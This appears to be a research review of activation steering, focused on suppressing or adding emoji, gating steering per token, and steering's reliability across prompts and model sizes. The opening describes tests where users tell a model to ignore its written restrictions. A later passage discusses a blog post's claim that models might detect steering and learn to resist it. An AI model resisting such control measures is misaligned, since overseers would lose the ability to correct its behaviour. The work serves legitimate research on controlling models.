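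The ranking changed when the user tried to override the restriction, with RePS vectors scoring higher than written instructions. Wu and colleagues wrote 20 rules, such as "Use only capital letters" and "Respond with emojis". The user's message asked for the behaviour and told the model to ignore any instruction against it. On Gemma-3-12B, the better of two placements of the written instruction scored 0.427, compared with 0.870 for RePS. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.275 and 0.734. A user's message can tell the model to ignore a written instruction, but it can't switch off the code that subtracts a vector. The vectors also did better on these 20 rules in the two larger models when the user didn't try to override the restriction, though the researchers had chosen the vectors' strengths on the same test.

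Subtracting the capitals vector can stop a model from writing in capitals without stopping it from stating that it will. In one of their examples, a user asked, in capitals, for gift-wrapping instructions in capitals only. With the vector subtracted, the model described its guide as "using all capital letters" but wrote it in ordinary sentences.

"Respond with emojis" provides direct evidence on emoji, which is rare in this area of research. Emoji were among the few features that the vectors suppressed well on Gemma-3-12B, along with exclamation marks and answers in a particular language. Passive voice, past tense and double line breaks were much harder to suppress. The researchers suggest that emoji are unusual in the model's normal answers, so the training examples provided more new information.

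A script scored each answer by counting its emoji. An answer with no emoji got full marks for suppression, one with one or two got half marks, and one with three or more got none. A good average score could therefore come from answers that mostly had no emoji or from many that had one or two. The result is good evidence that subtracting a trained vector reduces emoji even when the user asks for them, but not that it can eliminate them.

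### "Fewer emoji" and "no emoji"

Someone who only wants fewer emoji doesn't need a gate. In the calculation above, a shift of 0.7 halves the average from two emoji per answer to one, and such a small shift should do little harm to the rest of the text. A written request is still the easiest option and can also specify where emoji are welcome. Steering is more useful when the setting has to stay in effect throughout a long conversation or when a user tries to override it.

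A "no emoji" rule should be enforced by checking the output, preferably with a check that examines complete characters and backtracks when it finds an emoji. The check can also cover substitutes such as ":)" if someone lists them.

The two approaches could work well together. In the example with a 1% chance at each token, a check on its own would block an emoji about twice per answer, often where the model gave the emoji a high probability and the next-best token might be awkward. After a shift of 3, it would block one about once every ten answers. A written request might reduce this further, and could also steer the model away from substitutes that a list of banned characters would miss.

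## Why a vector works on one prompt and fails on another

Most of the results so far are averages over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. If a vector raises the average number of emoji per answer from one to two, it may have added one to every answer, or added three to half of them and removed one from the rest. The vector would be dependable only in the first case. The main studies of single prompts don't cover emoji, so this section relies on evidence about other behaviours, much of it from multiple-choice questions.

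### Vectors that backfire

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a model's attitudes and personality. One set tests for short-sightedness, for example by offering a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week. For each set, they took activations at the answer letter and computed a steering vector as the usual difference of means. They then steered two chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

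For each question, they measured

m = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

and fitted a straight line to m as the strength increased. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds 2 to the gap between the answers. A negative slope means that the vector backfires.

The slopes varied widely within every set of questions, and for several traits almost half of them were negative. The format of the answers explained some of this variation. A vector often worked much better when the answer showing the trait was, say, "Yes" rather than "No". Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter or word stood for the trait, which should have kept the vector from favouring any of them. The layout of a free-form response could matter in the same way for emoji. An emoji vector might work on prompts that lead to bullet lists and do little on prompts that lead to a single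 paragraph.

The researchers also changed the prompt after building the vector, by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Traits that were easy to steer before the change usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want steering for behavior the model wouldn't show on its own. For example, an emoji vector built from chatty questions may be least dependable in a formal setting where the model rarely writes emoji.

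In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked whether better training examples would help. He used Llama-2-7B and 36 of these question sets, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per set. Each training prompt had at least one of three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. The possible combinations gave seven types of prompt.

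Steering helped on average with all seven types of prompt, and no type was clearly the best. Depending on the type, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of the test questions. Across traits, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. For the six traits that steered best, it was still roughly 10% to 23%, depending on the type of prompt.

These figures sound worse than they are because Braun counts any fall in m as a failure, however small. Many of the questions counted as failures would still get the same answer. A vector that only added noise would fail on about 50% of questions, so the traits with failure rates near 50% probably had useless vectors rather than harmful ones. Llama-2 also dates from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models.

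Vectors built from different types of prompt mostly succeeded and failed on the same traits, even though vectors for the same trait could point in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. They agreed much less on single questions, where vectors from some types of prompt even tended to work when others failed. When one vector fails on a question, another for the same trait can therefore work, but switching vectors usually doesn't help with a trait that steers badly overall.

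### Agreement and separation

Braun found two properties of the training examples that predicted which traits would steer well. One is how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction, which he measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector.

Suppose activations have two numbers, and we have three pairs of examples for each of two styles:

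| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between paired examples | (3,0), (4,3), (4,−3) | (3,0), (3,4), (−3,−4) |
| Steering vector (their mean) | (3.7,0) | (1,0) |
| Cosine similarity of each with the vector | 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.6, −0.6 |
| Average similarity | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Average length of the differences, divided by the vector's length | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The individual differences have the same lengths for both styles, but for style B they largely cancel, which leaves a short vector. The third pair's difference points partly against that vector. If that difference would produce the style on that pair's prompt, adding the vector pushes the model away from the style.

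In Braun's data, the ratio in the last row was near 2 for the traits that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. Relative to their average, the lengths of the individual differences varied about as much for traits that steered well as for traits that steered badly. Variation in the direction of the differences therefore seems to be a bigger problem than some prompts needing a longer vector than others.

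The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates examples with the trait from examples without it. Braun measured how far each activation lies along the direction and computed

d′ = (gap between the two averages) / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose styled examples lie at 9, 10 and 11, and plain examples at 5, 6 and 7. The gap between their averages is 4, and d′ is 4.9. Adding 4 moves every plain example into the styled range. If the styled examples instead lie at 6, 10 and 14, and the plain ones at 2, 6 and 10, the gap is still 4 but d′ is only 1.2. Adding 4 then moves the plain example at 2 up to 6, which is only the average for plain text.

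Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions on which it backfired. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper from the same project, concludes that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour.

A high agreement score can be misleading, though. In the thesis, adding an instruction or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, ten pairs were enough for most traits to give nearly the same vector as the full set. Yet the resulting vectors steered no better. Probably the added text shifted every activation in much the same way, and much of that shift had nothing to do with how the model would answer. A vector made by adding "use emojis" to many questions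 would very likely score high for the same reason, so the score would be weak evidence that the vector works.

Separation also failed as a predictor in Bas and Novak's study of 50 behaviours. They had a judge score whole answers, whereas Braun looked only at the logits of the next token, so good separation may predict the effect on the next token better than the effect over several paragraphs. Another possible reason is that features that occur together with the target can contaminate the direction, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, if texts with emoji are also warmer than texts without, the two groups might be easy to separate even if the vector mostly represented warmth.

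### Angle and length

The same vector can also have different effects because activations differ in length. The toy model left out the rescaling before the unembedding, and that step matters here. Suppose it gives every activation a length of 4. The activations (0,2) and (0,6) then both become (0,4), so both give an emoji a probability of 1.8%. Adding the vector (3,0) before the rescaling produces very different results:

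| Activation | After steering | Similarity to the emoji direction | Emoji probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | (3,2) | 0.83 | 99% |
| (0,6) | (3,6) | 0.45 | 50% |

Adding the same vector changes the direction of an activation with a small norm much more than that of an activation with a large norm. The same steering strength can therefore affect two prompts differently even if their outputs look identical without steering.

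Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much of a concept is encoded in an activation's direction and how much in its length. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing.

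Length still affected the quality of the text. To study it separately, the researchers replaced each activation h with

h′ = β · ‖h‖ · (γ·u + √(1 − γ²)·p)

Here u is the steering direction and p is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to u, both with length 1. The number γ fixes the cosine similarity with u, and β changes only the length. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8 on ordinary text. It hardly changed the strength of the steered concept.

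Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that when an activation is strongly steered but its length is fixed, too little of it is left to represent everything else. In the formula, the part perpendicular to the steering direction is 71% of the original length when β is 1 and 86% when β is 1.2. Since layers usually rescale their input, the extra length presumably helps by making the activation larger relative to what later layers add to it.

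The best value of β at this setting was also the largest tested, so an even longer activation might have worked better. But in ordinary steering, which adds one fixed vector, scaling the activation back to its original length made little difference. The benefit of extra length may therefore apply mainly to methods that force every token to the same angle.

Activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in most of the Llama and Qwen models. If that holds at the layers people use to steer style, adding a constant emoji vector should have the least predictable effect in Gemma. Methods that adapt the strength to each activation, covered in the next section, are partly a response to this problem.

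### Strength and quality in summaries

Multiple-choice questions allow exact measurement, but a style vector has to work in running text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families while the models summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts meant to differ mainly in one property.

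These are the average scores for news summaries by the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters:

| Property | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for it | Steering at strength 1 | Steering at strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a given topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty (lower is simpler) | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
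| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, the spread of sentiment scores was 0.5 on either side of the mean, so quite a few summaries were presumably still neutral or negative. At strength 2, the spread shrank to 0.1, so a stronger push can make steering more consistent. For reading difficulty, however, doubling the strength raised the average again and roughly doubled the spread.

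Quality fell substantially in every model at strengths above 2. The models first invented facts that suited the steered property, then at greater strengths repeated words associated with it. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for reading difficulty. A vector that encodes only emoji use should also lead to fewer than sentiment does, since adding emoji needn't change any facts. A vector that also encodes cheerfulness might add good news that isn't in the article.

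The researchers got the best balance by combining moderate steering with a prompt that asked for the property. In Gemma 3 12B, this combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for the same shift. Steering controlled small models more strongly than prompting did, but the two were about equal in larger models.

Comparisons between steering studies often leave out how much steering degrades the model's output. According to the blog post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, many studies don't measure this damage or use measures that understate it. A vector's reported success rate can then reflect how much damage the researchers were willing to accept.

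### Does more of a direction mean more of a feature?

People who steer with vectors usually rely on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions. Hewitt, whose trained vectors came up in connection with the seahorse, aimed his experiments at two parts of it, which he takes from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic:

- *Intensity as scaling.* More of a direction means more of the feature.
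- *Composition as addition.* Adding two directions gives both features.

Hewitt found his vectors by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains the models themselves, rather than by averaging activations. The training made example answers for a task more likely and penalized changing the model's output probabilities too much. One task was to answer in a negative tone, for instance when describing a weekly visit to the corner shop.

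Increasing a vector's strength can change its effect instead of intensifying it. Hewitt's single vector for four tasks steered for a different task at each of four strengths, and not for the other three. If one of those tasks were adding emoji, turning up the strength could replace the emoji with something unrelated instead of adding more.

This is possible because later layers don't respond in proportion to what they receive. Suppose three units in a later layer together change the emoji's logit by

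max(0, c − 1) − 2·max(0, c − 2) + max(0, c − 3)

where c is the steering strength. The result is 0 at strength 1, 1 at strength 2, and 0 again at strengths 3 and 4. Other units could respond to other strengths in the same way. The approximation used earlier, in which the change in the logits is proportional to the strength, holds only for small pushes. The result is also compatible with the finding that concepts lie in an activation's angle, because each strength turns the activation by a different angle.

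In one example, the sum of two vectors steers the model toward an unrelated task, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their effects. A layer could produce this result with a unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b are the amounts of the two vectors. The unit outputs 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, and it outputs 1 when both amounts are 1.

Adding a vector for one concept can also shift other concepts if their directions aren't at right angles to it. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where the three directions can't all be at right angles. If they are evenly spaced around a circle, pushing an activation 2 units along one moves it 1 unit backward along each of the others. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but they may represent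 even more features. A vector for emoji could then slightly shift a dozen other features, and which of those shifts mattered would depend on the prompt.

One objection to Hewitt's vectors is that they are unnatural. Gradient descent will find a strange direction if one exists, but that doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses it or that averaging activations would produce it. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call other steering vectors more natural, since averages of activations are also odd, and trained vectors steer better with less damage. He accepts that a precise definition of naturalness may exclude his examples, and invites anyone who disagrees with him to propose one and show that it does.

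The point about performance is the weaker part of this reply, since a vector can work without resembling anything the model does by itself. At strength 1, a difference of means at least moves an activation by the distance between two averages taken from real text. This defence weakens as the strength rises, and Subbiah and colleagues searched strengths up to 5 for their emoji vectors, which can move an activation far beyond either average.

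Hewitt's experiments refute the claim that every direction behaves linearly, but he acknowledges that some may. Braun distinguishes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some approximately are. He considers the strong version almost certainly false and the weak one well supported. A good example of roughly linear behavior in style is the conciseness vector of Stolfo and colleagues, which made a film plot steadily shorter as its strength increased.

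Nadaf divides the hypothesis differently, into two claims: that information can be read from an activation with the unembedding, and that adding a vector can produce a behaviour. His task vectors often produced the behaviour even when the unembedding could not decode the information. Hewitt's results suggest a further division, because a vector that works at one strength may have a different effect at another. For an emoji vector, this means counting emoji in the output at every strength someone intends to use, and again whenever the vector is combined with another.

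### Will steering fail on stronger models?

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that vectors will become less useful as models improve. Steering works only when the push is strong enough to stop the model from recovering and answering as usual, but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent. The post predicts that this range of workable strengths will disappear.

Its author had Claude run a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about a caracara, which is a kind of falcon. Claude asked each model what type of bird a caracara is and recorded how often the answer contained "owl". It also gave the models five simple Python exercises to measure how much the steering damaged them. The smaller models answered "owl" while they could still write code, but the larger ones became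 incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range of steering strengths that changed the answer without breaking the model also narrowed as the models got larger.

The author presents this as a warning sign rather than proof. The test used only a few questions and the simplest kind of vector, which limits what it shows. One commenter recommended steering at more layers and reported finding no clear limit with a different method of their own on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author also suspects that false facts are an especially hard target, because larger models may store the right answer in more places and so resist interference better.

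Style has no such right answer for the model to recover, and the evidence on steering it is more encouraging. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the article at steering strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones, so the upper limit on strength may rise with model size. The trained RePS vectors also suppressed concepts about equally well in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and simple emotion vectors changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and chose.

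The post argues, in part, that models can sometimes detect steering and might learn to resist it. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of the detection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Other explanations account for much of the apparent detection, though he couldn't test the companies' most capable models. A model might also recover from steering without detecting it. After writing an out-of-place emoji, it could continue in the plainer style of the rest of the text.

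Training against a behaviour may be a more serious obstacle than size. In the summaries, most properties responded smoothly to steering, but toxicity barely appeared until strength 2, when the text was already deteriorating. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Companies now train chatbots to use fewer gratuitous emoji. That training is presumably much milder, but if it has a similar effect, adding emoji could become harder in newer models and removing them less necessary.

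## Applying the vector only where it is needed

A 200-token answer might have three or four natural places for an emoji, but a constant vector pushes equally hard at all 200 tokens. The obvious remedy is to let the strength depend on the activation:

h' = h + g(h)·v

Here v is the steering vector and g is a gate, a rule that turns the current activation into a strength. In ordinary steering, g is a fixed number. It can also be a threshold, which turns steering on when the activation meets some condition, or a function learned from examples, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's system. Stolfo's calibrated strength, z − h·u, is also a gate, but it measures how far an activation falls short of a typical value, which has little to do with whether the style belongs at that token.

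In the first toy model, the emoji vector was (3,0), and the activations (0,2) and (0,6) stood for the end and the middle of a sentence. The second number, h₂, tells the two apart, so a gate can use it:

| Gate | g(h) | Emoji probability at (0,2) | Emoji probability at (0,6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Fixed number | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Threshold | 1 if h₂ is below 4, otherwise 0 | 98% | 0.2% |
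| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(2h₂ − 8)) | 98% | 0.3% |
| Linear | (6 − h₂)/4 | 98% | 0.2% |

At the fixed strength, a sentence with twenty middle positions would contain about ten stray emoji. With the sigmoid gate, about one stray emoji would appear in every 18 sentences, compared with one in every 20 without steering. The linear gate has no upper or lower limit, so at (0,10) its strength would be −1, which would make emoji less likely.

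All of these gates depend on the activation containing something like that second number. For real emoji, whether it does is the main uncertainty.

### Learning a strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a sigmoid gate for each layer they steered. They tested it mainly on toxic language, and not on style or emoji. For a difference-of-means vector, the method has four steps:

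1. Collect 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless ones as targets, and another 32 harmless ones as controls.
2. Compute v from the toxic and target sentences as usual.
3. Average the activations over each toxic and each control sentence, and reduce each average to its five main components. An activation has far more numbers than there are sentences, so a classifier could otherwise separate the two sets by chance patterns.
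4. Train a classifier to tell the toxic averages from the control averages.

While the model writes, the classifier estimates how likely each activation is to belong to the toxic set, and the program scales the push accordingly:

g(h) = λ / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Training sets θ and b, and the user sets the overall strength λ. An activation that the classifier rates at 50% is steered at half that strength.

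The researchers measured toxicity on a separate set of prompts with an automatic classifier. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while keeping two measures of quality close to the unsteered model's. Perplexity on Wikipedia text could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU scores could fall by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
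| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means, gated | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS, which rescales and shifts each number | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS, gated | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |
| CAST, an older method with a threshold | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |

For difference of means, the gate removed 23% to 37% of the toxicity that constant steering left, with about the same loss of quality. But a learned strength didn't always beat a simple threshold. On the largest model, CAST left less toxicity than gated LinEAS and had a slightly higher MMLU score.

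Both quality measures use harmless text, on which the gate should be nearly closed. They show that the gate has little effect on such text, but they don't measure text quality when the gate opens. This matters because Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores can stay steady while steered text becomes much worse.

A demonstration about bananas suggests that a constant vector can disrupt unrelated text. The researchers steered from sentences about bananas toward refusals, using sentences of the same form about other subjects as controls. With a constant difference-of-means vector, the model continued the opening of a fairy tale with talk about programming. With a gate that applied the vector only where it was needed, the continuation remained a fairy tale about an old man and his children, even at twice the overall strength. But when the prompt was about a monkey that loves bananas, the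 gated vector produced a monkey that "lives in the file", which avoided bananas but made no sense. Combining the gate with a different steering method gave a more sensible result, in which the monkey ate cheese.

The gate also seems better at detecting whether steering is needed than where. When the researchers used it to blur bananas in generated pictures, it mostly left pictures without bananas unchanged, but in pictures with bananas it usually blurred much more than the banana. This could be because training uses averages over whole examples. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose averages because nobody had labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. Such labels are easy to produce for emoji, because they are visible in the text.

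### A gate written into the weights

A gate can also be part of the model. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, to make it better at mathematics. The small model often repeated the same lines until it ran out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights without any training, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93% to 33%.

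The MIT group presented this as a new way to program a network directly through its weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW et al., 2026) argues that the method is a form of activation steering. The edit always pushes the activations in the same direction, by an amount that depends linearly on their current values.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the algebra. Besides attention, each layer has a part called the MLP, which processes each position separately. It computes a list of intermediate numbers a, here 3,584 of them, and adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream:

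a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one text in each pair reasoning productively and the other looping. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, gave the loop direction v. Astra then replaced some of the fixed vectors, 64 in each of two layers, with

wⱼ − 6(v·wⱼ)v

Suppose v is (1,0) and w₁ is (2,1). The dot product is 2, so the edit subtracts 12 from the first number and leaves (−10,1). A vector that used to push toward looping now pushes away from it five times as hard, but only when a₁ is active. Over all the edited vectors, the change amounts to

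h' = h + (s·a)·v

where sⱼ is −6(v·wⱼ) for an edited vector and 0 for the rest. This has the same form as the other gates, except that it reads the MLP's intermediate numbers instead of the residual stream. Once someone has changed the weights, no extra code needs to run.

According to Barry, Astra found the direction v in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours on the gate, deciding which weights to change and by how much. In its trials on practice problems, removing the loop direction from all of the two MLPs' output raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%. The selective edit reached 55%, and a random direction reached 12.5%.

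ZhiW calls s a "sensing vector" and reports that training it, while keeping the direction fixed, improved on Astra's edit. Barry chose s by a different method. He labelled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive, and looked for the smallest s that satisfies two conditions:

- on looping tokens, s·a ≤ −δ, so the push away from looping has at least strength δ
- on productive tokens, |s·a| ≤ ε, so there is almost no push

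No s satisfies the conditions at every token, so the calculation penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. Barry then compared the results:

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Barry's s, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
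| Barry's s, direction from the model's own answers | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

Barry's gate performed as well as Astra's with one-eighth as many changed weights. The direction from Astra's short invented texts did slightly better on mathematics than the one from real answers. ZhiW also found that invented texts worked better, by a larger margin. This may be because the paired invented texts differ in little except the looping, whereas real answers that loop may also tend to be about harder problems.

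The edit improved the scores so much because it removed an obstacle. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites a rerun in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning mode switched off. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that Astra made only one attempt at each budget of trial runs. With 25 runs of the small model instead of 50, its edit reached 14.1%.

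Looping may not need a gate. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 of the same model's weights on its own correct answers. The most important changes fell on parts of the first three layers that are nearly constant from token to token, so an edit confined to them adds nearly the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

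With a 32,768-token limit, Syed's full-strength edits scored about 46% and Astra's scored 52.1%. With a 4,096-token limit, Syed's did better, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's largest at half strength gave 62.2% at the longer limit, which suggests that the two edits help in different ways. A constant push may help the model finish sooner, while the gated one may act mainly once a loop has started.

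A vector that steers a model away from looping can be applied at every token with little harm, because productive reasoning doesn't need loops. Emoji steering should benefit more from a gate that limits where the vector is applied, because a constant push toward emoji does damage in the middle of every sentence.

### Attention heads and queries

Another way to limit the damage is to steer a smaller part of the model. Izawa and colleagues chose three attention heads by measuring how much each head's output contributed to the persona vector at the layer where that vector formed. In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for all six character traits. Qwen's three heads are all in layer 20, and Llama's are all in layer 14.

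The researchers then compared the average trait score that each method could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or more. When they made Qwen humorous, steering the three heads gave a score of 60.7, while adding the vector to the residual stream gave 17.8 or 29.6, depending on where in the layer they added it. They tested both adding and suppressing each of the six traits, and steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were increasing malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

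When Qwen was prompted to adopt a persona, zeroing the output of the highest-scoring heads sharply reduced the trait while coherence and MMLU scores stayed steady, which suggests that the model uses these heads to express the trait. In two larger models, the relevant heads were spread over several layers, which may make them less convenient to steer.

Steering attention heads improves the vector v but does not change the gate g. A head's output reaches the residual stream through a fixed matrix, so adding a constant vector to that output has the same immediate effect as adding some other constant vector to the residual stream. An emoji vector built this way might have fewer unrelated effects, but it would still steer the model at every token.

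Changing an attention query, by contrast, has a limited effect that depends on the text so far. The query sets how much weight each earlier token gets, and the head's output is the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors. If two earlier tokens have value vectors (1,0) and (0,1), changing the query can move the output from (0.5,0.5) to (0.9,0.1), but never to (5,0).

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* compares steering queries with steering the residual stream. Steering the residual stream at layer 17 moved the activations in later layers 10 to 100 times further than steering queries did. Steering queries also changed the next-token probabilities much less, with comparable success on the task. These results measure how much steering disturbs the model, but the comparison doesn't include a coherence score. The method is also slow, because the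 model first writes a draft and the program then adjusts the draft's query features step by step.

Changing the queries could plausibly make the model attend more strongly to the words "use emojis" when the prompt contains them, but if nothing in the prompt concerns emoji, the model may have little relevant text to attend to. No one appears to have tried either case.

### What an emoji gate would need

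Nobody has published a gate for emoji, so the design below is an inference from work on other behaviors. A useful gate would have to combine three things: whether the user wants emoji, whether this is a natural place for one, and whether the answer already has enough. One simple version multiplies them:

g = c · w · p(h) · r(n)

Here c is the full strength, w is 1 if the user wants emoji and 0 otherwise, p(h) runs from 0 to 1 according to how well an emoji would fit, and r depends on n, the number of emoji used so far. If any factor is zero, the vector is not applied.

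The easiest part is determining whether the user wants emoji. If an app has an emoji setting, the program can use it without reading any activations. Stolfo's results show that several written formatting requests leave a recognizable trace in the activations at the end of the prompt, though emoji requests weren't among them. Unstated wishes are harder to detect. Emoji usually suit a birthday message but not a letter of condolence, and the emotion directions in Claude might help tell the two apart, since activations just before an answer predicted its tone well. But tone is an imperfect guide, because people also write cheerful emails without emoji.

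There is only indirect evidence that a model's activations mark the places where an emoji would fit naturally. The emotion directions track the upcoming text, and Vogel's readings showed an emoji component just before the model tried to write a seahorse emoji, but neither study tested for such places in ordinary text.

A simple test would be to take chatbot answers with emoji, label the position just before each emoji, and train a classifier on single activations instead of sentence averages. Barry's conditions would carry over almost unchanged, with strong steering at the labelled positions and almost none elsewhere. But the classifier would have to be very accurate. If a 200-token answer has three good places for an emoji, a classifier that wrongly triggers steering at 1% of the other positions will still do so about twice. Some of these apparent mistakes would be places where an emoji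 would have been fine but the writer didn't use one, so human readers would need to check a sample.

To check whether the text has enough emoji, a program can count them exactly and pass the number to the gate. No study discussed here has shown that a model's activations contain such a count. The nearest evidence is that activations shift in a consistent direction once the text starts to repeat itself. A direction like that might help detect a run of twenty hearts, but probably not the difference between two well-placed emoji and three.

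Closing the gate once an answer reaches its emoji limit wouldn't be enough to enforce the limit, because the model may add more emoji by itself. Suppose an answer in the toy model has ten sentences, each ending at (0,2), with a strength of 0.5 and a limit of two emoji. The push gives each ending a 73% chance of an emoji, so the answer reaches two after about three sentences. If the push then stops, the other seven endings add about 0.9 emoji on average. If it reverses to −0.5, they add about 0.05. A strict limit would still require blocking emoji at the output.

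In the toxicity experiments, each push moved the activation away from what the next layer's classifier detected, so the later gates became weaker. With emoji, gating at several layers could instead make the later gates stronger, even in the middle of a sentence, because each push would add to the signs of a coming emoji that the next gate detects. Computing p(h) once, at a layer before any steering, should prevent this within a token.

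A gate can also use many strengths, so Hewitt's warning that a vector's effect can change with its strength matters more here. An emoji vector tested only at strength 1 could have an unexpected effect at 0.4. A threshold gate reduces this risk because it uses only zero and the strength the experimenter has already tested.
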